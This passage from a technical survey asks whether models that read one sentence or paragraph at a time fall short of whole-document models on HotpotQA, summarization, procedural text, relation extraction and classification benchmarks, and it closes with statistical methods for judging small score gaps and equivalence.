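HotpotQA has no candidate list, so the researchers made one for each question from the answer and nine random entities in the text. The no-context baseline got 68.0 percent, and two models with access to the text got 70.0 and 68.8 percent. The researchers concluded that models trained on multiple-choice questions do not learn multi-hop reasoning. But when they trained the better of the two models, BiDAF++, to mark the answer in the text and only afterwards restricted it to the ten options, it reached 76.0 percent. The small lead over the no-context baseline was therefore partly a result of the training method. On WikiHop, the same change brought no gain, and the model got 59.9 percent, about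 the same as the baseline.

### Why the factored model did not beat the whole-document model

Chen and Durrett also write that BiDAF++, which reads all the paragraphs and marks an answer, "still underperforms the Factored BiDAF model", and so could be doing no more than good single-sentence reasoning. On HotpotQA, BiDAF++ scored 42.45 percent exact match and 56.46 F1, while Factored BiDAF scored 57.2 percent.

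These numbers are not comparable, because BiDAF++ had to produce the right words while Factored BiDAF only had to pick a sentence that contained them. Every exact match by BiDAF++ also locates a sentence with the answer, so under the easier rule it would score 42.45 percent plus the cases in which it chose the right sentence but the wrong words. Such cases can be very common, as they were for the regression model in *SQuAD*. A fair comparison would measure how often the words BiDAF++ marks lie in a sentence containing the answer, and its score on that measure could well be above 57.2 percent.

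The whole-document model appears to do even worse on WikiHop, at 46.13 F1 against 66.1 percent, but the same objection applies. Training was also less reliable there, because the researchers treated the first appearance of the answer anywhere in the documents as the correct location. The results support the claim that question and sentence together are often enough to locate the answer in these benchmarks, but they do not show which model is better.

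### One paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues avoided this problem because their single-paragraph BERT produces answers, which they scored with the same F1 metric as other systems. The table compares their model with entries on the public leaderboard in March 2019.

| System | F1, ten paragraphs given | F1, all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph BERT (validation data) | 67.08 | 38.40 |
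| BiDAF baseline (validation data) | 58.28 | 34.36 |
| QFE | 68.06 | 38.06 |
| DFGN + BERT | 68.49 | not listed |
| DecompRC | 69.63 | 40.65 |
| BERT Plus | 69.76 | not listed |
| Cognitive Graph | not listed | 48.87 |

With ten paragraphs, the best listed system was only 2.7 points ahead. The scores without a note come from the hidden test set, but that probably matters little, since the BiDAF baseline scored 58.28 on the validation data and 58.99 on the test set. The difference between encoders matters more, because single-paragraph BERT beat the BiDAF baseline by almost nine points even though the baseline could read all ten paragraphs together. BERT's pretraining on a large amount of other text helped more on HotpotQA than access to the other paragraphs.

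To see what the model relied on, the researchers cut each question down to five tokens, starting from the question word. A question about what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* became "What government position was held", which doesn't indicate whose position it is. F1 fell from 67.08 to 52.13, so for a large share of the questions, the model needed only the type of answer from the question.

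People can also answer many bridge questions without the gold paragraph that links the question to the answer. In a study with graduate students in language processing, one group saw all ten paragraphs for 200 bridge questions and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw every paragraph except the linking one and scored 82.06. The second group could still compare the other nine paragraphs and rule out answers, so the study tests whether the linking paragraph was necessary, not whether a paragraph-local model could succeed.

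Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They set aside four because the listed answers were wrong or ambiguous.

| Category | Share | Example | What the paragraphs offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | Several universities, so the link to Hefferline is necessary |
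| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer | Only one actress with a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | The industrialist, famous for shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures | One founder of Kaiser Ventures, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | One sentence with everything needed |

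By this count, 69 percent of bridge questions did not need both paragraphs. Yang and colleagues put the figure at 6 percent for all questions, and the distractors explain only part of the difference. A question in the "weak distractors" group might become multi-hop if another paragraph described a second actress in government. The redundant and single-hop questions, 34 percent together, can be answered from one paragraph whatever the distractors are. The two teams seem to have judged these questions by different criteria, one by the reasoning a question describes and the other by what a reader could leave out.

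The human study suggests that even the 27 percent may be too high. With a paragraph missing, the students' F1 would have dropped to about 64 if they had failed all such questions, or about 76 if they had guessed between two plausible answers each time. They scored 82. However, they may have known some of the answers already, and the difference is uncertain by a few points because the study used 200 questions and different people in each group.

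### Comparison questions and the open-domain version

The paragraph-local model did much worse on comparison questions. Min and colleagues used automatic rules to sort these questions by the operation needed to answer them. In 45 percent, the answer always depends on both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Single-paragraph BERT scored 54.46 F1 on this group, which is close to chance because most comparison questions have two possible answers. It scored 56.16 on the 36 percent where one paragraph is sometimes enough, and 70.54 on the 17 percent where one paragraph is always enough. An example from the last group is whether Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers was from England. If Roth's paragraph shows that he was from elsewhere, the answer must be Childers.

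This is good evidence that many comparison questions require combining paragraphs, but it doesn't show that whole-document models of the time were combining them. Yang and colleagues' baseline, which had access to all ten paragraphs, scored 55.05 F1 on comparison questions, while the weighted average for single-paragraph BERT is about 58. The whole-document model therefore has no advantage on these questions, probably because neither model could do the task well.

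The paragraph-local model also did badly in the open-domain version, scoring 38.40 F1 on ten retrieved paragraphs. The search program often failed to retrieve the paragraph with the answer, so the drop may not mean that questions become multi-hop once there are many more candidate answers. For a question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects, it missed the paragraph on bonobos because the question does not contain the word "bonobo".

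A further experiment separates the effect of failed retrieval from the effect of more competing paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the model scored 39.12 F1, and adding the gold paragraphs raised this to 53.12. Failed retrieval therefore lowered the score by about 14 points. The remaining 14 points, between 53.12 and the original 67.08, come from having hundreds of competing paragraphs instead of eight. Reading one paragraph at a time was still often enough to score 53 among 500 candidates. The researchers also chose eight distractors to mislead the model, but it recovered most of its score after being retrained on them.

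### Selecting sentences separately, reading them together

Single-paragraph BERT has to both find the evidence and give the answer without comparing paragraphs. Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, split these jobs between two models. In their system, Quark, one BERT model scores each sentence using only the question and the sentence's own paragraph. The system fills an input of about 500 tokens with the highest-scoring sentences, along with the title and first sentence of each paragraph they come from. A second BERT model then reads all of this together and gives the answer.

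In the first step, Quark's five highest-scoring sentences included all the supporting facts for 90 percent of the multi-hop questions, even though a sentence's relevance can depend on another sentence. For example, "Obama was born in Hawaii" is relevant to a question about the birthplace of the 44th president only if another sentence identifies Obama as that president. Groeneveld and colleagues infer from Quark's result that finding the evidence in HotpotQA is not itself a multi-hop problem.

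Reading the selected sentences together did help with the answer. Quark scored 81.21 F1, 14 points above single-paragraph BERT, but most of that gain came from using a larger BERT. With a BERT of the same size, Quark was about 2 points ahead. That gap is a better estimate of what joint reading adds on HotpotQA than any comparison on the 2019 leaderboard, although the two systems also differ in how they choose their input and in training.

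The researchers also tested a sentence-local scorer, which sees only the question and one sentence at a time. They had to pass its ten best sentences to the second model, instead of six, to include all the supporting facts for 90 percent of the questions. The F1 of the final answers fell only from 80.92 to 78.59. The second model still read those sentences together and could make connections that the scorer had missed, so 78.59 is not the score of a sentence-local system.

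Context mattered more in a system that passed on fewer sentences. In *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019) trained a recurrent network to choose a short sequence of sentences, usually one or two, which another BERT model used to answer the question. The answers scored 60.2 F1 when the system encoded each candidate sentence alone, and 65.5 when it encoded each sentence as part of its paragraph. The selected sentences contained the answer almost equally often (72.5 and 74.1 percent of the time), so most of the difference must come from something else. The researchers suggest that an extractor without context selects sentences that resemble the question but don't lead to the answer, and that these confuse the answering model.

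The additional context in that comparison came only from the same paragraph. It can show what "it" refers to in "It was established in 1991", for example, but it cannot connect two articles. The result is therefore evidence that sentence-local encoding loses something on HotpotQA, but it doesn't show how much paragraph-local encoding loses. A second experiment comes closer to measuring that. Chen and colleagues compared their network, which takes the sentences already chosen into account, with a classifier that classifies each sentence separately. The network's advantage was 1.4 points on HotpotQA, 1.7 on a harder subset and 0.3 on WikiHop. Differences this small could come from chance in training.

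Reading one paragraph at a time worked much less well with a different kind of model. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) used an entailment model, which estimates whether a text implies a given statement, to separate gold paragraphs from distractors. It reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen gold paragraph scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was only 0.669 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.951 on SQuAD, even though the statement already contained the correct answer. When the model scored pairs of paragraphs, it separated the two gold paragraphs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.881.

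The model needed the second gold paragraph, not just more text. It assigned an average entailment probability of 0.540 when given two gold paragraphs and 0.127 when given a gold paragraph joined to a distractor, even though the combination with the distractor was longer on average.

Quark's success and this failure are compatible because the two systems have to meet different standards. An entailment model should accept a paragraph only if it supports the whole statement, and a paragraph about Shirley Temple's government position does not by itself establish that she played Corliss Archer. A question-answering model only has to give the right answer, which it can do if Temple is the only actress with such a position. One paragraph can therefore be enough to answer a HotpotQA question correctly without justifying the answer. Because of this difference, language models gave worse answers when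 Kumar used entailment scores to discard paragraphs one at a time than they did with no filtering.

### Large language models

The question-answering experiments of 2019 and 2020 used models trained on the benchmarks. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) points out that such experiments tested mainly for simple word matching, and that large language models might avoid multi-hop reasoning by using subtler cues. Large language models can also answer from memorized facts, which the older models largely could not do.

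In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a modern no-context baseline. They gave language models HotpotQA questions without passages or answer options and counted exact matches.

| Model | No passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 71% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 60% |

On MuSiQue, a later benchmark of multi-hop questions built from connected single-hop ones, GPT-4o got 27 percent without passages and the other three models got between 9 and 17 percent. Fang and colleagues take such scores as a sign that the models have memorized parts of the benchmarks. General knowledge would also raise the scores, since HotpotQA asks about facts from Wikipedia, and some correct answers may be guesses. A model that already knows an answer can give it whether it encodes the paragraphs together or separately, which raises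 both scores in a comparison and narrows the gap for a reason unrelated to the encoder.

The researchers also rewrote questions to contradict the originals but left the passages unchanged, so the old answers should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40 percent of the HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o to 18 percent and DeepSeek-V3 to 13 percent. The researchers attribute these errors to memory as well, but a model that only looks for the right type of answer in the text would make the same mistake.

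*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by deleting evidence, much as the 2019 study had done with people. It gave 300 HotpotQA questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. With the full text, the three models averaged 81.2 percent correct. With the supporting facts deleted from one of the two gold articles, they averaged 69.7 percent. They averaged 81.5 percent when unrelated text of similar length was deleted instead, so the missing evidence caused the drop.

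To focus on questions that a model can answer, Tao and colleagues calculate a "behavioral necessity rate". Let I be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with the full text, and H_i the set of deletions they try for question i. Let D_ih be 1 if the answer is still correct after deletion h, and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{BNR}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h\in H_i}(1-D_{ih})$$

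The rate would be 100 percent if every correct answer depended on every piece of evidence. It was 27.4 percent on MuSiQue and 16.6 percent on HotpotQA, where about five out of six correct answers stayed correct after a deletion.

Shortcuts in the supporting facts alone cannot explain how low the rate on HotpotQA is. Unlike the human study, this test also deletes evidence from the article that contains the answer. Kumar found that 502 of 700 sampled HotpotQA questions had the answer in only one of the two gold paragraphs. If a model could take the answer only from the supporting facts, one of the two deletions for each of these questions would remove it, and the rate would be about 36 percent. Even if every comparison question were an exception, the rate would be about 25 percent. The models must often have found the answer in other sentences or supplied it from memory, and their scores without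 passages make memory a likely source.

Neither of these studies made a language model read each paragraph separately, so they do not provide a new gap to compare with the 2019 figures. They do show that correct answers on HotpotQA still often stay correct when some of the evidence is removed. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the necessity rate measures whether an answer stays correct after a deletion, not whether the model used the deleted sentences when it had them. A model might connect the two articles when both are present and rely on memory when one is missing.

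## The same comparison in summarization, process descriptions, relation extraction and classification

On other tasks, the results of similar comparisons range from a 25-point lead for the whole-document model to a five-point lead for a model that reads a few sentences at a time. Part of this range comes from the tasks, because some texts state in one sentence what others spread over several. The rest comes from the choice of measure and other differences between the models.

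### Summarization

Kedzie and colleagues tested models that summarize a text by choosing sentences from it. They used three collections of news articles, along with personal stories from Reddit, meeting transcripts, and medical papers. Their main score was ROUGE-2 recall, the share of adjacent word pairs in a human-written summary that also occur in the model's summary.

They ran two comparisons. One varied the sentence encoder, which was a recurrent network, a convolutional network or a plain average of the sentence's word vectors. The other varied whether choosing one sentence affects the choice of later ones. The table shows five of the six collections.

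| System | CNN/DailyMail | New York Times | Reddit | Meetings | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the text | 24.4 | 32.3 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Averaged word vectors | 25.6 | 35.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 17.7 |
| Recurrent encoder | 25.3 | 35.9 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 16.7 |
| Convolutional encoder | 25.1 | 35.1 | 13.2 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Averaged vectors, dependent choices | 25.3 | 35.6 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
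| Averaged vectors, trained on shuffled texts | 21.7 | 25.6 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Near-best possible choice | 36.2 | 48.9 | 16.2 | 8.7 | 25.0 |

An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it is the same for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". It still matched or beat the other encoders on every collection. Making the choices depend on each other also didn't reliably improve results.

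In both comparisons, the researchers kept the network that connects the separately encoded sentences, so neither measures the gap between a sentence-local and a whole-document model.

The results of training on shuffled texts give a rough idea of how much scores would drop without the network that connects the sentences. Kedzie and colleagues put the sentences of each training document in random order and then tested on normal documents. On both news collections in the table, the score fell below that of copying the opening. On Reddit stories and meetings, it did not fall significantly. The model had no explicit position feature, so it must have learned a sentence's position from the order in which the connecting network received the sentences, or from the style of opening sentences. A sentence-local model could use only the style, so it could trail by several points on news. Adding each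 sentence's number as an input might close much of that gap.

Sentence content mattered surprisingly little in news. Removing every noun from the CNN/DailyMail articles, in training and testing, lowered the score by 0.1 points. In the meetings, it lowered the score by 1.7 points, a large share of a score of 5.5.

### Process descriptions

The gap was much larger on ProPara, a benchmark built from 488 short descriptions of processes such as photosynthesis and introduced in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018). A model has to determine whether each participant in a process, such as water or sugar, is created, destroyed or moved, and at which step and where this happens.

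The researchers built two models, ProLocal and ProGlobal. ProLocal encodes one sentence at a time. It predicts what happens to a participant in that sentence and marks the words that give its location before and after. A fixed rule then fills in the missing locations by keeping each participant where it is until a sentence describes it moving. ProGlobal encodes the whole paragraph again for each step, with labels for the previous, current and following sentences. It also uses its own prediction from the previous step.

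| Question | ProLocal | ProGlobal | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change happen? | 62.7% | 63.0% | 91.7% |
| At which step? | 30.5% | 36.4% | 87.7% |
| Where? | 10.4% | 35.9% | 63.0% |
| Average | 34.5% | 45.1% | 80.8% |

ProLocal and ProGlobal score about the same on whether a change happens, but ProGlobal scores 25.5 points higher on where it happens. In one example, carbon dioxide enters a leaf and becomes part of a mixture, which then forms sugar. The sentence about sugar doesn't mention a place, so ProLocal cannot identify one, while ProGlobal correctly placed the sugar in the leaf. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues found that the sentence describing a change omits the end location about 30 percent of the time.

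That cannot be the whole explanation, because ProLocal also failed on most of the remaining questions. One likely cause is that the fixed rule copies a wrong location to other steps, where nothing corrects it. ProGlobal makes a new decision at every step, and its text encoder has twice as many hidden dimensions as ProLocal's. The study includes no model that combines ProLocal's encoder with ProGlobal's way of carrying information forward, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from encoding.

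The gap also depends on the measure. *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) lists the same two models' results on a document-level measure, which scores predictions of what a process uses up, produces, converts and moves. ProLocal has an F1 of 50.7 and ProGlobal 51.9. ProLocal finds fewer of the changes (recall of 36.8 against 48.8 percent), but a larger share of its predictions are right (precision of 81.7 against 61.7 percent). By the usual formula, ProGlobal's listed precision and recall would give an F1 of 54.5, so the gap may be 3.8 points rather than 1.2. Either gap is less than half the 10.6 points in the table above.

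Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of context within their own, stronger model. When they hid all the sentences after the current step, its average F1 over five runs fell from 71.3 to 69.8. Only the context changed, but the model still received every earlier sentence, so the 1.5-point drop measures only the benefit of the later sentences.

Ma and colleagues then adapted their model to TRIP, a benchmark of paired stories that differ in one sentence. One story in each pair contains a contradiction. For example, John forgets his notebook at home and later takes it out of his bag. Neither sentence is odd by itself, so a model has to compare them. An earlier system that encodes each sentence separately picked the plausible story 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for Ma and colleagues' model. The earlier system both picked the plausible story and found the two conflicting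 sentences in 19.1 percent of cases, compared with 76.3 percent for the newer model.

Both systems use the same pretrained RoBERTa, but again the encoding is not the only difference. The earlier system decides for each sentence separately whether it is part of a conflict. In 47.6 percent of the test examples, it marked more or fewer than two sentences and failed automatically. Its second score therefore could not exceed 52.4 percent, however good its encodings were.

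### Recipes

Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, came closer to a matched comparison. Their models predict whether a given ingredient is present at each step of a recipe, either under its own name or as part of a mixture. Both versions in the table use GPT, a transformer that reads from left to right. One receives the ingredient and the current step, and the other also receives all earlier steps. The last row is a rule with no learning that counts an ingredient as present from its first mention onward.

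| Method | F1 | Recall, named ingredients | Recall, ingredients in mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, current step only | 71.7 | 87.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT, with earlier steps | 80.2 | 88.2% | 82.7% |
| Present from first mention on | 74.6 | 84.9% | 87.8% |

The gap is 8.5 points. Most of it comes from mixtures, as expected, because an instruction to pour the mixture into a pan does not list the ingredients in it. The version without earlier steps still found 72.5 percent of these ingredients. Gupta and Durrett explain that words such as "add" and "mixture" often mean that many ingredients are in use, so a model can do well without tracking any of them.

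The model with context may also be using it in a simple way. The rule in the last row uses earlier steps only to check whether a name has already appeared, yet it beats the version of GPT that doesn't see those steps. To distinguish tracking from use of this rule, the researchers looked at 1,049 cases where an ingredient is absent from one step and returns in the next as part of a mixture. Their best type of model got only about half right. Its most common error was to treat the ingredient as present in both steps, as the rule does.

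They also found that deleting the verbs from the recipes lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 79.1 percent, while deleting the names of all other ingredients lowered it only to 82.7 percent. A model that tracked each mixture's contents should probably have depended more on those names. Gupta and Durrett conclude that their models rely largely on verbs and on direct mentions of the ingredient. The gap is therefore good evidence that earlier steps help, but weak evidence that the model follows what happens to the food.

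### Relation extraction

In document-level relation extraction, a model takes a text and two entities mentioned in it and predicts how the entities are related, for example that Espoo's country is Finland. The best-known benchmark, DocRED, uses Wikipedia text and 96 relation types.

In *Three Sentences Are All You Need*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) counted how many sentences the annotators had marked as evidence for each fact, in documents that average eight sentences. The annotators had marked one sentence for 49.7 percent of the facts, two for 34.3 percent, three for 8.4 percent, four or more for only 3.8 percent, and none for 3.7 percent.

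The researchers then built a model that reads only short sets of sentences, called paths. If the two entities appear within three consecutive sentences, those sentences form a path. A path can also link entities further apart through one or two other entities. For example, one sentence places the Espoo Cathedral in Finland and another connects a parish to the cathedral, so the two sentences form a path from the parish to Finland. If neither rule yields a path, the researchers pair each sentence that mentions one entity with each that mentions the other. A recurrent network (a BiLSTM) encodes each path separately, and for each relation the model keeps the highest probability from any path.

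| Model | F1, entities in the same sentence | F1, entities in different sentences | F1, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, whole document | 57.1 | 43.5 | 51.1 |
| GAIN, a graph network, whole document | 61.7 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| BiLSTM, one path at a time | 62.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 |

With the same type of encoder, the model that reads in pieces is five points ahead. In the two middle columns, which are from the development set, the lead is about as large when the entities are in different sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that the paths help by leaving out irrelevant text. This seems plausible, since the paths for a pair of entities contain only 2.7 different sentences on average.

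But this model is not sentence-local, because the network reads all the sentences of a path together, and the rules for building paths have already searched the whole document for a chain of entities. This is the evidence selection problem described earlier, in which part of the reasoning happens before encoding. The result supports the claim that a few sentences are usually enough, but it does not show that a model could read those sentences separately.

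Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023) asked in *Did the Models Understand Documents?* what trained whole-document models rely on. Annotators marked every word a person needs to infer the relation for each of 7,342 facts in 699 DocRED documents. At least 45.1 percent of the facts required several sentences, close to the 46.5 percent that follows from Huang and colleagues' count.

The researchers then altered the documents and tested six models, all based on BERT or RoBERTa:

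| Change to the document | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Mask all the evidence words | Models keep 79 to 89 percent of the relations they had predicted |
| Reverse the meaning of an evidence word | Models keep 90 to 95 percent |
| Exchange the entities' names within a document | F1 falls from 61–67 to 14–23 |
| Substitute names absent from the training data | F1 falls from 61–67 to 6–8 |

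Models given only the names of the two entities still reached an F1 of 53, about 85 percent of their normal score. If one entity is Věra Čáslavská and the other is "Czech", for example, citizenship is a good guess. Unfamiliar names may also make it harder for a model to recognize what kind of thing an entity is, so the last row of the table probably overstates how much the models depend on having seen particular names. The masking result does not have this problem, because the names stay in place. It shows that most predictions did not depend on the words that justify them.

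These results fit those of Huang and colleagues if giving an answer and justifying it are different tasks, as they were on HotpotQA. Almost half the facts need several sentences to justify them, but a model can often guess the relation from the two names. A sentence-local model that received both names with each sentence might therefore come close to the whole-document score. The names may also explain part of the path model's success, since every path contains them.

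### Classifying sentences in the news

Some classification tasks require a label for each sentence, so the comparison is between giving the model the sentence alone and including the surrounding text. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting*, the study of German climate news described earlier, adding the preceding sentence raised BERT's F1 by about ten points for detecting threats and by about the same for solutions. The way the researchers prepared the data makes it hard to tell how that sentence helps.

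Coders marked whole passages in 440 newspaper articles, and the researchers then split the passages into sentences and gave each sentence its passage's label. A sentence can therefore be labeled a threat even if only the sentence before it describes one. The preceding sentence then helps the model predict the label without changing what the target sentence means.

The researchers also split the sentences randomly into training and test data, so sentences from one article could end up in both. They kept all the positive sentences and used about 80 percent of the data for training. If a positive test sentence follows another positive sentence from the same passage, there is roughly a four-in-five chance that the model was trained on the earlier sentence and its label. A model that has memorized this label can reuse it, but only if its input includes the earlier sentence. The researchers acknowledge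 that the split may have inflated BERT's scores. Splitting by article would remove this problem, but fixing the inherited labels would require coding each sentence separately.

More context led to different errors in different studies of large language models without task training. In the climate study, Llama 4 Maverick received the full article and often labeled neutral sentences as solutions because the surrounding text discussed solutions. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, a model assigned labels less readily when given the full article, and its recall fell from 0.476 to 0.411 while precision hardly changed.

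### Emotion in conversation

Jeong and Nyamathi (2026), in *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, widened the context step by step to see where the gain stops. Their main dataset, IEMOCAP, contains conversations between two actors, and the model has to name the emotion in each turn. A pretrained encoder, which the researchers did not train further, converts each turn into a vector without seeing the others. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then reads the vectors of the preceding turns and the current one. When no context is given, a small feed-forward network replaces the LSTM. The scores are F1 weighted by how common each emotion is, averaged over ten training runs.

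| Preceding turns | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four emotions | 64.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| Six emotions | 52.4 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 63.7 |

Ten turns bring most of the gain, and the score stops rising after thirty. The gain is largest for sadness, at about 22 points, and smallest for anger, at about 8. Jeong and Nyamathi suggest that angry turns often contain words that reveal the emotion, while a sad speaker may say only "I see" or "yeah".

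All of the improvement comes from the aggregator, because the encoder never processes two turns together. Context adds almost 16 points, but a whole-document encoder might add little more. The improvement also doesn't require a cross-sentence interaction. If a speaker stays sad for several turns, an additive model could add up the signs of sadness from each turn and reach the right answer.

The choice of aggregator also matters. With ten preceding turns, a slightly different version of the model scored 77.8 with the LSTM and 72.8 with a transformer instead. It scored 64.0 without context, so context seems to add about 14 points with the LSTM and 9 with the transformer, though the transformer result comes from a single training run.

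On MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, context did not improve the score, which was 59.2 without context, 58.9 with five preceding turns and 59.1 with ten. Jeong and Nyamathi point out that these dialogues average 9.6 turns, compared with 89.3 in IEMOCAP. Their short length would explain why ten turns are no better than five, but not why five are no better than none.

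Turns in MELD can contain several sentences, which also allowed a direct, small-scale test of separate encoding. Encoding the sentences one at a time and then combining the vectors scored 61.5 without context, 2.3 points more than encoding the whole turn. On IEMOCAP, the two methods did about equally well. The encoder was fixed, so it could not be trained to make better use of the sentences together, which may have favored separate encoding.

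## What a small gap does and does not show

A reader might draw any of four conclusions when a sentence-local model scores almost as high as a whole-document model. The table shows how strongly that small gap supports each one.

| Conclusion | Support from a small gap | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the benchmark is solvable without cross-sentence interactions | Good, if the sentence-local score is high | An aggregator that does not combine the sentences itself |
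| Encoding the whole document adds little on this benchmark | Good | Matched models, enough questions and enough training runs |
| The trained whole-document model ignores interactions | Weak | Tests that change this model's input |
| The model could not use interactions on other texts | Almost none | Tests on texts where the answer depends on them |

The claim that a benchmark can be solved without cross-sentence interactions depends on the sentence-local model scoring well, so a small gap between two low scores does little to support it. On HotpotQA's comparison questions, for example, the gap was small because both models scored close to chance.

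A small gap does not show whether the whole-document model ignores interactions between sentences, because the model may combine sentences even where an easier method would work. Results from single-paragraph BERT are therefore evidence about HotpotQA, while the DiRe probe, covered later, tests trained multi-hop models.

A small gap does not by itself show that the model could not use cross-sentence interactions elsewhere. A model that finds the contract by picking the only city in the text may still follow the folders when the text has two cities. Even if it fails on that text, the same architecture might learn to follow the folders from different training data.

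### The same score from different answers

Suppose researchers give two models the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Sentence-local right | Sentence-local wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-document right | 620 | 100 | 720 |
| Whole-document wrong | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The whole-document model scores 72 percent and the sentence-local model 70 percent, but on 180 questions one model is right and the other wrong. The whole-document model gains 100 of these questions and loses 80, which leaves the 2-point gap. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for errors in other AI systems' work, splits accuracy differences in this way and reports the losses as well as the net result.

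The 100 gains are a good place to look for questions that require several sentences, but some may be due to chance in training. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, fine-tuned the same BERT model twice on MultiNLI with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training examples. The two copies differed by only 0.1 points in accuracy but gave different predictions for 8 percent of the examples. On 7 percent of the examples, a larger BERT was right and the smaller one was wrong, while on 4.5 percent the reverse was true. Two copies of the same model could therefore have produced much of that disagreement.

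To separate real differences from chance, Zhong and colleagues trained 50 copies of each model size and calculated how often each size got each example right. They then mixed copies of both sizes into two groups and compared the groups to estimate how large the differences would be by chance. The largest model was worse than the smallest on at least about 4 percent of the examples, despite being 10 points better overall. The same method would work for comparing encoders. If nearly all copies of the whole-document model answer a question correctly and nearly all copies of the sentence-local model fail, the difference is probably not due to chance.

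Training on a different sample of the data can change even more predictions. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), retrained chemistry models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the dataset, but their predictions differed in 8.0 to 21.8 percent of cases.

Copies of a model can also agree on a benchmark but disagree more on other test sets. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that copies of BERT agreed over 90 percent of the time on most ordinary test sets. On sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, copies agreed 88 percent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 82 percent if they did not.

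Large language models with similar scores also disagree on individual questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models on the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Pairs with comparable accuracy gave different answers to 16 to 66 percent of the questions, or 16 to 38 percent among models with accuracy above 60 percent. These figures include questions to which the two models gave different wrong answers, so they are not directly comparable with the 180 disagreements in the example.

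### No significant difference is not equality

The 1,000 questions are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. Let b be the number of questions that only the whole-document model got right, c the number that only the sentence-local model got right, and n the total. The standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{180-0.4}}{1000}\approx 0.0134$$

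or 1.34 points. The 95 percent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives −0.6 to 4.6 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes 4 points, which many researchers would consider a real advantage.

Researchers often mistakenly report such a result as "no difference". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that the same result can occur when a real effect is hard to detect in the available data. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is probably too small to matter, provided that the researchers first decide how large a difference would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing this margin on the smallest effect of interest.

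Suppose the margin is 3 points. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one to reject a gap of 3 points or more in favor of the whole-document model and one to reject a gap that large in the other direction. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, both reject exactly when the 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and 3. Here that interval is −0.2 to 4.2, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

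With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the 90 percent interval would run from about 1.0 to just under 3.0 points. The researchers could then conclude that the whole-document model is better, but by less than their margin.

These intervals account for chance in the choice of questions, but not for how the scores might change if both models were trained again. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated comparisons of two training methods. When scores varied strongly between runs, intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time instead of 95. Averaging more runs did not fix this, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

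Their alternative is to treat each training run as one observation. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores from single runs, and δ the margin. If the two methods are in fact equally good, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence requires roughly

$$n\ge 17.1\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method, assuming the usual 5 percent error rate. If scores vary by 1 point from run to run and the margin is 1 point, that means 18 runs of each model. With a margin of 3 points, the formula gives only two, but Knopov and Shvai do not trust it below five runs and recommend using at least five. A larger test set reduces the part of s that comes from having few test items, but not the part that comes from training.

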